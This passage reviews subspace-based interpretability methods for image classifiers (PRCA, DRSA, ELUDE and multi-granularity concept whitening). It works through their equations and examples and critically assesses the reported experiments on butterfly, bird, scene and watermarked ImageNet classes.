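When LRP reaches the layer under study, each neuron's relevance has the form R_j = a_j c_j. The context vector **c** is the model's response, where c_j is the relevance that neuron *j* receives per unit of activation. If the rest of the network were linear, **c** would be the class's weight vector **w**, and relevance would equal contribution. In earlier layers, **c** differs from image to image.

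LRP assigns relevance to neurons, so the researchers needed a place in the network where each subspace has neurons of its own. They created one by inserting two linear steps after the layer:

**h** = Uᵀ**a**, then **a**′ = U**h**.

U is a square matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and Uᵀ is its transpose. Multiplying the activation vector **a** by Uᵀ rotates it, and multiplying the result by U rotates it back. So **a**′ equals **a**, and the network's output is unchanged for every image. The analyst divides the columns of U into blocks U_1, U_2 and so on. Each block spans one subspace, and **h**_k = U_kᵀ**a** lists the coordinates of **a** in subspace *k*.

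The relevance of a subspace follows from LRP-0. Block *k* adds the vector U_k**h**_k to **a**′, so it supplies the fraction (U_k**h**_k)_j / a′_j of neuron *j*'s activation and receives that fraction of R_j. Since R_j = a′_j c_j, the a′_j cancels and leaves (U_k**h**_k)_j c_j. Adding this up over all the neurons gives

R_k = (U_kᵀ**a**)·(U_kᵀ**c**).

The relevance of a subspace is the dot product of two projections onto it, one of the activation vector and one of the model's response, so a pattern has zero relevance if it is absent or if the model does not respond to it. In a convolutional layer, the same U applies at every position, and the relevances are summed over positions.

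Summing over all the blocks gives **a**·(UUᵀ**c**), which equals **a**·**c** because UUᵀ is the identity. The relevances of the subspaces therefore add up to the total relevance of the neurons. This conservation property corresponds to the completeness relation for a linear final layer and is an equally weak guarantee.

Conservation also allows large relevances of opposite sign. Suppose a layer has two neurons, an image produces activations (3, 1), and the response is (0, 1). The neurons have relevances 0 and 1. With axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the activations have coordinates 2.6 and −1.8, the response has coordinates 0.8 and 0.6, and the relevances are 2.08 and −1.08. These still add up to 1, but one is negative, although neither neuron had negative relevance.

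LRP can continue backwards from **h**_k to the image, following only the relevance that passed through subspace *k*. This gives a score R_pk for each pixel *p* and subspace *k*, and so one heatmap per subspace. These heatmaps sum to the ordinary LRP heatmap. Where the ordinary heatmap shows a wing as uniformly important, the subspace heatmaps can show that its orange area matters through one subspace and its white spots through another.

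The same formula for R_k works with integrated gradients, where **c** is a gradient averaged along a path. It also works, with an approximation, for Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over many possible orders. With these two methods, the subspace heatmaps generally don't add up to the ordinary heatmap. Both methods are also slower, which matters because each image needs one heatmap per subspace.

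### PRCA

PRCA chooses the subspace of a given dimension whose average relevance is highest. If the columns of U now span only that subspace, the problem is to maximise the average of (Uᵀ**a**)·(Uᵀ**c**) while keeping the columns perpendicular and of length 1. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

Σ = average of (**ac**ᵀ + **ca**ᵀ),

where **ac**ᵀ is the table of all products a_i c_j. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Here each eigenvalue is twice the average relevance along its eigenvector, so the best subspace uses the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Standard software finds them directly, without a gradual search.

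Replacing **c** with **a** turns PRCA into uncentred PCA, which doesn't subtract the average first. Suppose, for example, that two images have activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the response is (0, 1) for both. The average of **aa**ᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so PCA picks the first axis, which the model does not use. For PRCA, the products of the first activation with the second response are 3 and −3, which cancel. The only nonzero entry in Σ is a 2 for the second axis, so PRCA picks that axis, where the average relevance is 1.

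The cancellation depends on having both images. With the first image alone, PRCA would pick a direction close to (0.58, 0.81), with a relevance of 2.08. That is about twice the total relevance of the image, and the perpendicular direction has the remaining −1.08. A PRCA subspace can thus have more relevance than the whole layer, as happened in the researchers' experiments. In VGG16 with LRP, the average total relevance was 11.47, while the PRCA subspace had 13.63. With Shapley values the figures were 17.22 and 44.69, so everything outside the subspace must have contributed about −27. The researchers interpret the negative part as inhibitory signal that PRCA removes. Some of it may be inhibition, but a choice of axes can also produce it, as in the two-neuron example.

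### Testing one relevant direction

The researchers tested whether a subspace matters with patch removal, a common check on heatmaps. They calculated a heatmap from the relevance that passes through the subspace, then removed image patches of 16 × 16 pixels, most relevant first, and filled the gaps from the surroundings. If the heatmap marks the evidence for the class, the class score falls quickly. They measured this as the area under the score curve, so lower is better. Like the blurring test in the aircraft study, patch removal changes pixels rather than activations, so it measures only how well a subspace locates evidence in the image.

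The tests covered 50 ImageNet classes and seven classes of scene. For each class, the researchers collected 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training images. VGG16 means the version from the TorchVision software library, called VGG16-TV in the study, and NFNet-F0 is a newer and more accurate convolutional network. These are results for a single direction:

| Relevance kept for the heatmap | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP |
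|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 |
| Most relevant neuron | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 |
| PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 |
| PRCA direction | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 |

PRCA's direction beat the other single directions in every setting. On NFNet-F0, the PCA direction, along which the activations were strongest, located the evidence worse than a random direction did. This is good evidence for including the model's response when choosing a direction.

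PRCA clearly did better than keeping the whole layer in only one of six settings, VGG16-TV with LRP. On the second version of VGG16 with LRP, the difference was within the error, and in the other four settings the whole layer did slightly better. The researchers also emphasise PRCA's advantage, which would mean that discarding the other directions makes the heatmap more accurate. It is safer to conclude that one well-chosen direction out of 512 locates the evidence for an ImageNet class nearly as well as the full layer. For that purpose, at least, a subspace of several dimensions isn't necessary.

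PRCA maximises an average, so cases with large relevance dominate it. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) uses the approach to find a small subspace that preserves the margins between classes (the distances between their logits). It reports that the leading directions of the original PRCA tend to favour classes with large margins. Its own version prevents the objective from becoming negative, and about 100 dimensions were then enough to recover the original accuracy. This bias towards large margins in the original PRCA suggests a problem for fine-grained classification, because classes that look alike are likely to have small margins, so the directions that separate them may come late in the ranking.

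### DRSA

DRSA looks for several subspaces at once. It starts from the positive part of each subspace's relevance for each activation vector *n*:

R⁺_kn = max(0, (U_kᵀ**a**_n)·(U_kᵀ**c**_n)).

The objective combines these numbers with two kinds of generalised mean. The mean M^p raises every number to the power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. DRSA maximises

M^½ over subspaces *k* of [M² over activation vectors *n* of R⁺_kn].

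The inner mean, with power 2, is higher when a subspace's relevance is concentrated in a few places. If its relevance for two activation vectors is 2 and 2, the mean is 2. If it is 4 and 0, the ordinary average is still 2, but the inner mean is 2.83. The outer mean, with power ½, is higher when relevance is divided evenly among the subspaces. Two subspaces that score 2 and 2 have a mean of 2, but scores of 4 and 0 give a mean of 1. Together, the means favour subspaces that are each strongly relevant on some patches, with no single subspace accounting for nearly all the relevance.

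DRSA's optimisation problem has no direct solution, so the method improves a random starting point step by step. The researchers first rescale the activation and context vectors, which makes the optimisation more stable. They then create a random rotation matrix U and cut it into *K* blocks of equal size. Each iteration changes U slightly in the direction that raises the objective most, then restores the right angles between its columns by replacing U with U(UᵀU)^(−½). The researchers run 5,000 iterations from each of three starting points, keep the result with the highest objective and sort its subspaces by average relevance. On a 2018 workstation graphics card this took about ten minutes for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536.

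The objective uses only each subspace's total relevance, so the axes inside a subspace are arbitrary, as in a block-sparse featurizer. Unlike the subspaces from the clustering methods, DRSA's are perpendicular by construction and together fill the entire layer. Because they are perpendicular, each one's relevance can be computed without solving for all of them jointly. There is no residual, so background, noise and anything else the layer represents must go into one of the subspaces.

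### Testing several subspaces

The test for DRSA modifies the patch-removal procedure. Each subspace ranks the patches by its own heatmap, and every step removes the top patches from all the rankings. A patch that several subspaces choose disappears only once. The procedure therefore favours subspaces whose heatmaps highlight different places, all of them important. The researchers compared four subspaces from each method:

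| Division of the layer | VGG16-TV, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | not applicable |
| DRSA without the model's response | 3.20 | 1.96 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 |

On VGG16-TV, random subspaces lower the score from 5.97 to 4.07, which is 60% of the improvement that DRSA achieves. Much of the gain therefore comes simply from dividing the relevance. The remaining gap between DRSA and random subspaces is several times the reported error of 0.20, so the optimisation also contributes to the gain.

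The NetDissect row uses groups of neurons to which Network Dissection, the labelling method from the section on single units, gave the same label. The 512 neurons in this layer share 114 labels, or between four and five neurons per label. The comparison is uneven because four such groups would typically contain fewer than 20 neurons, while the four DRSA subspaces have 128 dimensions each and cover the whole layer. A score of 3.36 is respectable for such a small part of the layer.

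The row "without the model's response" comes from replacing **c** with **a**, which makes the method look for strong activations instead of strong relevance. Including the response, which is the method's central idea, improved the patch-removal score by 0.39 on VGG16-TV but made no difference on NFNet-F0, the more accurate network. The researchers also measured separability, which is high when different subspaces assign relevance to different pixels. On NFNet-F0, DRSA scored 1.94 with the response and 1.13 without it. This suggests that the response changes the heatmaps there in ways that patch removal doesn't detect. But separability is calculated from the same relevance scores that DRSA optimises, so it is a less independent test.

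A more basic limitation for fine-grained work is that the test favours subspaces whose heatmaps cover different parts of the image. Two subspaces that perfectly separated a wing's colour from its texture would have overlapping heatmaps and could score no better than a single subspace.

The zebra class gained the most, followed by the drilling platform and the steam locomotive. The study describes the zebra's evidence in one place as shape, texture and surroundings, and in another as the body, the legs, the top of the body and other features. The heatmaps are consistent with both descriptions, so the names are less precise than the scores.

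### Six kinds of butterfly

To learn about the visual differences between butterfly classes, the researchers used their most accurate model, NFNet-F0. It classifies 82% of ImageNet images correctly, against 72% and 70% for the two versions of VGG16. ImageNet has six butterfly classes: admiral, ringlet, monarch, cabbage, sulphur and lycaenid. The researchers took 125 training images of each and collected activation vectors from Stage 1, an early part of the network. They used LRP with γ = 0.1 to calculate the model's response, then ran DRSA with eight subspaces on all six classes together. The images were labelled only by class, not by colour or wing pattern.

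Next they had to decide which subspaces belong to which class. A pattern may be visible in only some photographs of a species, for example when the wings are closed, so the average relevance could be misleading. The researchers instead called a subspace specific to a class if

75th percentile of R_k on that class > 85th percentile of R_k on all six classes.

This means that at least a quarter of the class's images must be among the 15% of all images where the subspace is most relevant. They applied the rule to validation images, which neither the network's training nor DRSA had used. ImageNet has 50 of these per class, so the top 15% is 45 of the 300 images, and about 13 of them must come from the same class. Ten of the 48 combinations of class and subspace passed, compared with about one expected by chance if relevance had nothing to do with class.

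| Subspace | Visual pattern, as the researchers describe it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Yellow surfaces | Ringlet, sulphur |
| S4 | White dots | Monarch (wings and body), admiral (wings) |
| S5 | Orange and black wing texture | Monarch |
| S7 | Prominent orange pattern on the wings | Admiral |
| S8 | Dotted pattern on the wings | Ringlet |
| S2, S3, S6 | No description in the main discussion | Cabbage |

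The entry for the cabbage butterfly follows from the counts. The study reports that every subspace other than S1 and S4 matched one class and that the cabbage butterfly matched three subspaces, which leaves none for the lycaenid. The example images support this reading, because the researchers chose them by relevance for every class except the lycaenid, whose image they picked at random. The lycaenid family has many species, which may share no pattern that one of eight subspaces could represent.

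In a three-dimensional plot with the relevances of S4, S5 and S7 as axes, monarchs spread out along S4 and S5, admirals spread out along S4 and S7, and the other four classes stay near the origin. The network's evidence for a monarch therefore appears to combine white dots, which are also evidence for an admiral, with an orange and black texture specific to the monarch. An ordinary heatmap would highlight the wings of both butterflies without separating the dots from the texture. Shared subspaces like S4 could shorten an explanation of many classes.

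### Illustration and measurement in the butterfly study

The link between subspaces and classes was measured with a stated rule on images that played no part in the search, and the number of matches is well above chance. But each image's relevance is computed for the logit of its own class, so a monarch's score on S5 is what S5 adds to the monarch logit, and an admiral's is what S5 adds to the admiral logit. The scores can therefore differ because the images contain different patterns or because the network uses the same pattern differently for the two classes. The plot also depends on knowing the correct labels, since an unlabelled photograph would have a different position for each class one tried.

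For the same reason, the results don't directly show which subspaces lead the model to choose one species over another. White dots support both the monarch and the admiral, so S4 may raise both logits by nearly the same amount and hardly affect the choice between them. One could measure this by calculating the difference between each subspace's relevance for the two logits on the same image. The study doesn't do this, and the rule for matching classes to subspaces is only an indirect substitute.

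The descriptions in the table are illustrations based on heatmaps for example images, which the researchers chose to show all the patterns clearly. For each class, they found each image's lowest relevance among the matching subspaces and took the image where this value was highest. "White dots" is a plausible name for what S4 highlights on a monarch and an admiral. Testing it would require changing the dots, for instance by painting them over or recolouring them, and checking that the relevance of S4 falls while that of S5 stays the same. The butterfly study does not do this. It also does not remove S5 from the activation vectors and count how many monarchs the network still recognises, which would test whether the subspace matters to the decision.

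The butterfly analysis also does not compare its subspaces with other ways of dividing the layer. In the patch-removal tests at a later stage of the same network, subspaces found without using the model's response scored equally well. Strong and distinctive wing patterns might therefore appear as subspaces even without the relevance calculation. Repeating the butterfly analysis without that calculation would have shown how much it adds.

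These six classes are easier to tell apart than those in most bird or aircraft datasets. Many of them differ in their main colour, and some cover several species. The results show that DRSA can find patterns shared by some of the classes and patterns found in just one. It is not known whether it would separate two species of ringlet that differ in the number of spots.

### Watermarks and manipulated heatmaps

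Another of the researchers' examples, the ImageNet class "carton", is a better test of a single subspace because the answer is known. Many of the carton photographs carry watermarks in Chinese characters, and earlier work had found that VGG16-TV uses the watermark as evidence for the class. One of the four subspaces DRSA produced was relevant mainly on the watermark. On 100 new images, 42 of them with watermarks, this subspace's relevance separated watermarked images from the rest with a score of 0.909, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.842 for clustering whole heatmaps.

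The researchers then added watermarks to a quarter of the images of four classes that resemble cartons, such as crates and envelopes. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark subspace's above-average relevance from the carton logit recovered 3.6 percentage points without retraining, compared with 4.8 points from retraining the last layer on images with artificial watermarks. Subtracting any of the other subspaces helped less. Unlike the butterfly study, this experiment tries to change the model's decisions, and they change in the expected direction. It is also a favourable case, because a watermark looks unlike the rest of the picture. Even so, the researchers found other evidence in the watermark subspace, so they subtracted only the excess.

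Researchers used PRCA to study manipulated explanations. An attacker can make invisible changes to an image that leave the prediction the same but make the LRP heatmap resemble that of an unrelated image. For 50 images of Tibetan terriers, the researchers calculated heatmaps from only the leading PRCA direction. These were closer to the original heatmaps than to the attacker's target. When they added more directions, the target reappeared. The result suggests that this kind of attack works mainly through directions with little relevance for the class. However, the experiment covered only one class and one network, and the attack targeted the ordinary heatmap. An attacker who expected PRCA could target the PRCA heatmap instead.

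### Choices that affect the subspaces

The analyst chooses the number of subspaces before running DRSA. With eight subspaces for six butterfly classes, some subspaces had to combine more than one pattern, or some patterns had to be left out. The researchers varied the number from 2 to 16 on VGG16 and found that DRSA usually outperformed the version that doesn't use the model's response. This shows that the result of the comparison is stable, but it doesn't show which number is right or whether S4 would still represent white dots with sixteen subspaces.

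The subspace sizes are also fixed, and in the patch-removal tests each subspace had a quarter of the layer's dimensions, which is 128 in VGG16 and 384 in NFNet-F0. This is far more than in the blocks of DINOv3 or the concepts of MCD. A name such as "white dots" can describe the patches where a subspace of this size is most relevant, but it can hardly describe everything the subspace contains. The results also don't show that the pattern itself needs several dimensions. Applying PRCA inside each subspace would show how many of its directions carry the relevance, which might be only one for some patterns.

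DRSA's objective counts only positive relevance, so the method doesn't search for subspaces that carry evidence against a species. A fine-grained classifier may also use such evidence, for example to rule out a species because the wings have a border that the species lacks. Negative relevance still appears in the heatmaps once the subspaces are fixed.

The vector **c** comes from LRP, so a different attribution rule would change the subspaces as well as the heatmaps. For NFNet-F0, the researchers compared five values of γ. In the patch-removal test for ordinary heatmaps, 0.01 scored 3.54 and 0.1 scored 3.64, but they chose 0.1 because its heatmaps looked less noisy. That is a reasonable choice for heatmaps that people have to read, but it means the butterfly subspaces depend partly on a judgement about appearance.

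NFNets raise a further difficulty because some of their steps multiply each channel by a number between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the activations. The researchers' version of LRP treats these numbers as constants. If a wing pattern affects the decision by changing one of them, it gets no relevance for that effect. DRSA could then miss a subspace that the network uses, and the conservation check would not reveal this because all the relevance would still go to some subspace.

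## Bird and scene classifiers with labelled and unlabelled concepts

With DRSA, the analyst has to name each subspace by eye. Another approach starts from properties that people have already labelled, such as the 312 attributes of CUB-200-2011, and measures how much of a classifier they account for. No list of labels is complete, so the explanation also has to cover unlabelled properties. ELUDE explains as much of a trained classifier as it can with labelled attributes, then fits a small subspace to what they leave out. Multi-granularity concept whitening (MGCW) instead changes the classifier, reserving a subspace for each body part with room for unlabelled properties.

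### Attributes first, then a subspace

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) run a classifier on images that have yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "tree" or "floor", and record the class it predicts for each image. They then fit a simpler classifier to reproduce these predictions, including the mistakes, from the attribute labels.

In the first step, the simpler classifier uses only the labels. Each class score is a weighted sum of them, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights sets many weights to zero. The second step keeps these weights and adds a term based on **a**, the activation vector of the original network's last hidden layer:

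class scores = W**t** + VU**a**.

Here **t** lists the attribute labels as zeros and ones, and W holds their weights. The matrix U has *r* rows and reduces **a** to *r* numbers, which V turns into class scores. The second term therefore depends only on the part of **a** in an *r*-dimensional subspace, where *r* is called the rank.

Fitting both terms at once would not work, because VU could copy the network's final layer and make the attributes unnecessary. Fitting the attributes first credits them with everything they can predict, including evidence that comes from other concepts. For example, if beds are labelled but curtains are not, and the network recognises bedrooms partly by their curtains, the explanation will credit "bed" with some of the curtains' contribution.

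Attribute evidence can also end up in the subspace. The fitting procedure doesn't force the subspace to be uncorrelated with the attributes, although Ramaswamy and colleagues describe it that way. If the penalty shrinks an attribute's weight from 2 to 1.2 and the layer also encodes that attribute, the second step can supply the missing 0.8 through U. The two terms of ELUDE can therefore overlap, whereas MCD's residual is perpendicular to the concepts it leaves out.

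### The share of predictions explained

Ramaswamy and colleagues call a prediction explained if the simpler classifier chooses the same class as the original network. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of scenes, a second ResNet-18 trained on CUB, and a concept bottleneck model, which computes the bird's species from predicted scores for labelled concepts. These are the percentages explained:

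| Classifier | Attributes alone | Attributes and subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7 | no subspace needed |
| 16 scene categories | 46.2 | over 70 with *r* = 4, over 75 with *r* = 8 |
| 200 bird species, concept bottleneck | 29.4 | over 80 with *r* = 8 |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 26.6 | over 80 with *r* = 32 |

Six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough for the indoor-outdoor decision. The attribute labels came from a different image collection than the one used to train the scene network, so even a linear classifier given the whole activation vector could not match every prediction. It matched 97.7% for two categories and 78.0% for sixteen, which are the practical upper limits.

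For all 365 of the network's scenes, the combined explanation reached over 65% with 32 dimensions and over 70% with 64. The attributes alone never predicted 46 of the 121 scenes that the network chose most often.

The 46.2% for sixteen categories is an average over very uneven results. The attributes reproduced 99% of the network's "home/hotel" predictions and none of its predictions in seven other categories. A collection with fewer homes would have given a lower figure. The 29-point difference between 46% and 75% doesn't measure how much the subspace can reproduce by itself, because it might also reproduce some of the predictions that the attributes do.

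Ramaswamy and colleagues choose the rank by finding how many dimensions of **a** could mimic the network without any attributes, then subtracting the number of attributes in use. For sixteen categories they found 32 dimensions and 29 attributes, which suggests a rank of 3, though the results levelled off only at 8. The figure of 32 is puzzling. Sixteen scores that are linear in **a** can depend on at most sixteen directions, so any further dimensions may have made the fitting easier but cannot have been necessary. A subspace of eight dimensions is small compared with the layer's 512 channels, but it is half the possible maximum. The result for the concept bottleneck model is more impressive, because its 200 species scores could depend on as many as 112 directions. (Elsewhere the paper gives 16 dimensions, not 8, as the size needed to complete that explanation.)

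### Why attributes explain so few bird predictions

A concept bottleneck model computes the species entirely from its concept scores, yet an explanation based on the true labels for the same 112 concepts reproduces only 29.4% of its predictions. The scores must therefore contain information that the labels lack, which researchers call leakage. For example, a score for "orange bill" can vary with the species even among birds whose bills all have the same label. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important attributes for each species in their explanation with the ten most important in the model's own weights, and on average only two matched.

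The labels themselves are weak evidence of species, so this result does not show that the model ignores its concepts 70% of the time. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of classifier on only the labels recorded for each photograph. The best identified 37.5% of species correctly, while concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The two experiments differ in their targets and training data, but both suggest that any explanation limited to these labels will fail to account for most predictions.

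The usual training labels make this weakness hard to see. Concept bottleneck models generally learn from labels set by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species gets the same labels, even if the tail is out of view. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels matched the photograph's own labels in only about 82% of cases. A model can therefore score highly on concepts by recognising the species first and filling in its typical properties. When the researchers restricted a network to small image patches, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the labels themselves support.

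The ordinary ResNet-18 needed a rank of 32, compared with 8 for the bottleneck model. Ramaswamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary model relies less on the attributes. Most of the support for this claim comes from the ranks, since the attribute-only shares differ by less than three points. The ranks are not fully comparable, because ELUDE analysed a layer of 112 concept scores in the bottleneck model and a general feature layer in the ordinary one.

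### One subspace for fourteen classifiers

If the subspace holds visual information that the attributes lack, it should help explain other decisions made from the same layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 365-way scene network into sixteen output layers, or heads, one for each broad category. Each head chooses among the specific scenes in its category. In two categories, nearly every test image received the same prediction, which left fourteen fine-grained heads.

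They compared four sources for the subspace as the rank grew: a separate fit for each head, a joint fit for all fourteen, the subspace from the earlier sixteen-category explanation, and a random subspace. In every case, each head had its own attribute weights and V. Subspaces fitted to the fine-grained heads explained more than the sixteen-category subspace, which did much better than the random one. The directions that distinguish a home from a shop evidently also help distinguish some kinds of home from others.

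A subspace fitted to only three heads needed rank 64 to explain the heads as well as a rank-16 subspace fitted to all fourteen. This is a fourfold increase, though the paper calls it slight. The heads also cover scenes as different as bowling alleys and galleries, so the test provides little evidence about classes that differ in one small part.

To see what the subspaces contain, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest and lowest values along each row of U. In the four-dimensional subspace for the sixteen categories, one direction picked out castle-like buildings. Several directions for the 365-way network still mixed concepts, as did those for the ResNet-18 trained on birds. In the bottleneck model, some directions picked out a species, such as the roadrunner, which the attributes had never predicted. These directions show which species needed more evidence, but they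 don't show what that evidence looks like.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that directions mix concepts when the rank is too low. The choice of axes may also be a cause, because the axes inside the subspace are arbitrary, as in DRSA. The directions might look more or less mixed with a different set of axes.

### Whitening and rotation

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes hybrid concept bottleneck models, which add unlabelled activations alongside the concept scores to hold information that the labelled concepts leave out. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that a model could then predict the class from the unlabelled activations alone. MGCW is designed to restrict what each unlabelled direction can represent.

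It builds on concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, introduced as a replacement for one of a network's normalisation layers. Whitening subtracts the average activation vector **m** and rescales the rest:

**x** = M(**a** − **m**), with MᵀM = Σ⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Afterwards every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated.

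Without this step, directions can be misleading. If images of one concept average (10, 1) and images of another average (10, −1), the two directions are only 11 degrees apart. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Removing the correlations helps when the activation vectors form a long, thin cloud, which also makes unrelated concepts point the same way. In one layer of a ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between images of different concepts of about 0.74 without concept whitening and 0.05 with it.

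Whitened vectors remain whitened after any rotation, so the method can rotate the perpendicular axes **q**_1, **q**_2 and so on to give images of concept *k* a high average value of **q**_k·**x**. Training alternates between improving the classification and rotating the axes towards their concepts. After one further pass through the training data, scene classifiers stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy.

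Whitening also makes the axes uncorrelated, although the bird features they represent may be correlated. Blue napes and blue backs often occur together, so two uncorrelated axes cannot both track them exactly. Chen and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed perpendicular subspaces in which axes within the same subspace could be correlated. MGCW adopts the subspaces but still whitens every axis.

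### A subspace for each body part

Barton, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* that plain concept whitening cannot express that a blue nape and a red nape are properties of the same part. Their method, MGCW, gives each broad concept, such as the nape, a group of axes. Some axes in the group have a label, such as "red nape", and at least one has no label.

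Training uses images cropped to the relevant part and enlarged. A crop labelled "red nape" pushes the red-nape axis towards itself. A crop that is known only to show a nape goes to whichever nape axis responds most. The rotation maximises

(average of **q**_k·**x** over crops with label *k*, summed over labels) + λ × (average of the largest **q**_j·**x** among the part's axes, over crops of that part, summed over parts),

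and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose a nape crop produces 0.3 on the axis for black, 0.1 for green, 0.2 for red, 0.4 for white and 0.9 on the free axis. The free axis has the largest response, so the rule turns it further towards that crop. If the white axis had responded with 1.0, the rule would have turned that axis towards the crop instead, and away from white napes. The rule therefore makes a free axis more likely to represent whatever the labels miss, but does not guarantee it.

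The larger set of bird concepts has 36 labelled properties in nine groups: back, beak, belly, eye, leg, nape, tail, throat and "general". Adding one free axis per group gives 45 axes, but the late layers of a ResNet-18 have 512 channels, so most of the layer remains unassigned unless each group gets many more free axes. Barton and colleagues tried several free axes per group, and training remained stable, but they describe those runs as exploratory.

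Each labelled axis in MGCW is meant to represent one property, unlike the axes inside a DRSA or ELUDE subspace, and the rule assigns each crop to a single axis. The unit of explanation is still a direction, and the subspace indicates which part of the bird the direction belongs to.

### Blue napes and green leaves

To test the free axes, Barton and colleagues labelled black, green, red and white napes by colour and added blue napes labelled only as napes. They placed the module at the seventh of eight positions in a ResNet-18. The eight images that most activated the free nape axis shared a colouring that none of the labelled axes covered, and the researchers concluded that the axis had isolated the blue napes.

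This example is encouraging but easy, because blue was the only colour without a label and the one free axis had only that colour to capture. Eight images can show that the top-ranked birds are blue, but not how many blue-naped birds rank lower. The researchers had the withheld labels, so they could have scored the free axis as they scored the others. Many birds with blue napes are also blue elsewhere, so the images don't establish that the axis responds to the nape.

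Several of the images that most activated the green-nape axis had green leaves in the background and no green nape. Barton and colleagues attribute this to labelling mistakes, which are common in CUB, where one online worker labelled each photograph. Another explanation fits equally well. A rectangular crop around a nape usually includes some background, and an axis could learn to respond to green anywhere in the crop. The network then applies the same rotation at every position in the image, so an axis in the nape subspace can also respond to leaves. Recolouring the leaves and measuring the axis's activation again would help to distinguish the two explanations.

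The axes also depend on where the module is placed. At the first two positions, many axes responded to the background or the image's overall colour. Colour axes became reliable at the fifth and sixth positions, and axes for shapes such as a forked tail became reliable only at the last two.

### Concept purity and accuracy

Both whitening papers measure concept purity by the AUROC of an axis. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher on the axis than a randomly chosen image without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Barton and colleagues report these averages for ResNet-18 on CUB, with the module at position 7:

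| Concept set | MGCW | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Small (9 properties of the eye and nape) | 0.80 | 0.69, concept bottleneck |
| Large (36 properties) | 0.82 | 0.77, concept bottleneck |
| Large | 0.822 | 0.670, plain concept whitening |

The gain over plain concept whitening is the most relevant, because both methods had the same labelled concepts and differed mainly in the grouping of axes and the extra crops that grouping can use. On scenes, where the concepts are distinct objects such as animals and sports equipment, the gain largely disappeared at the deeper positions. Barton and colleagues attribute this difference between birds and scenes to how easily the properties of neighbouring body parts get mixed up.

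An axis can have high purity for the wrong reason, because purity measures only how the axis ranks images. Saralajew and colleagues found that even concept scores computed from small patches relied on the bird's head as a proxy for properties of the body, wing and tail. Purity also doesn't depend on what happens after the layer, so a very pure axis may have no effect on the predicted species.

Most versions of MGCW lost less than 2% of accuracy, and none lost more than 5%. The losses were smallest with the module at positions 3 and 4, but purity was highest near the end of the network, so the best purity and the smallest loss may require different positions. In a comparison of four architectures, each with the module at its most accurate position, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 improved slightly on birds, while ResNet-18 and VGG-16 lost a little accuracy.

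### Comparing an axis only with its siblings

Barton and colleagues also report a "masked" score, which compares each property only with others of the same part. The masked score for the large bird set is 0.865, compared with 0.616 when all parts are included. They present this difference as evidence that the subspaces organise the layer.

A simpler reading is that the whole difference comes from changing the comparison set. An image has the same value on the red-nape axis whether or not the other axes are considered. If the score uses that value, as in the paper's definition of purity, only the images used as negatives have changed.

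The two scores together also reveal how the axes perform against other parts. For any one property,

overall AUROC = *s* × (AUROC against siblings) + (1 − *s*) × (AUROC against other parts),

where *s* is the fraction of negative images that are siblings. With 36 properties in nine groups, a property has three siblings among 35 alternatives on average. If all properties have equally many images, *s* is about 0.09, and the AUROC against other parts comes out at about 0.59. This is a rough estimate, because the groups differ in size, but a larger *s* would make it lower still. On these figures, a red-nape axis ranks red napes well above black ones but barely distinguishes them from bellies and tails. That is the confusion between parts that the subspaces were supposed to prevent.

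The figure of 0.616 is uncertain because it appears to describe the same network, concept set and position as the purity of 0.822, and the paper does not explain the difference. If 0.822 is the right overall score, restricting the comparison adds only 0.043. If 0.616 is right and measures the same thing as the purity scores, MGCW does worse than plain concept whitening, which scores 0.670.

Running the same sibling test on plain concept whitening would show whether the subspaces help. Barton and colleagues argue that the test is not well defined there, because plain whitening has no subspaces and the grouping would exist only during evaluation. But the calculation needs only an axis for each property, which plain whitening can provide, and a list of that property's siblings. The masked score is still useful to someone who already knows that a crop shows a nape and wants to know its colour.

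### The choice between two similar species

Neither paper measures how much a subspace contributes to the choice between two similar classes. ELUDE comes closer, because its class scores are sums. For species A and B, the gap is

(**w_A** − **w_B**)·**t** + (**v_A** − **v_B**)·U**a**,

where **w** and **v** are the rows of W and V for each species. The second term is the subspace's contribution to the gap. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report it for any pair of birds, and it would describe their simpler classifier, not the original network. They fitted that classifier to the predicted species alone, so a narrow decision and a clear one count the same, and the sizes of its gaps need not match those of the network.

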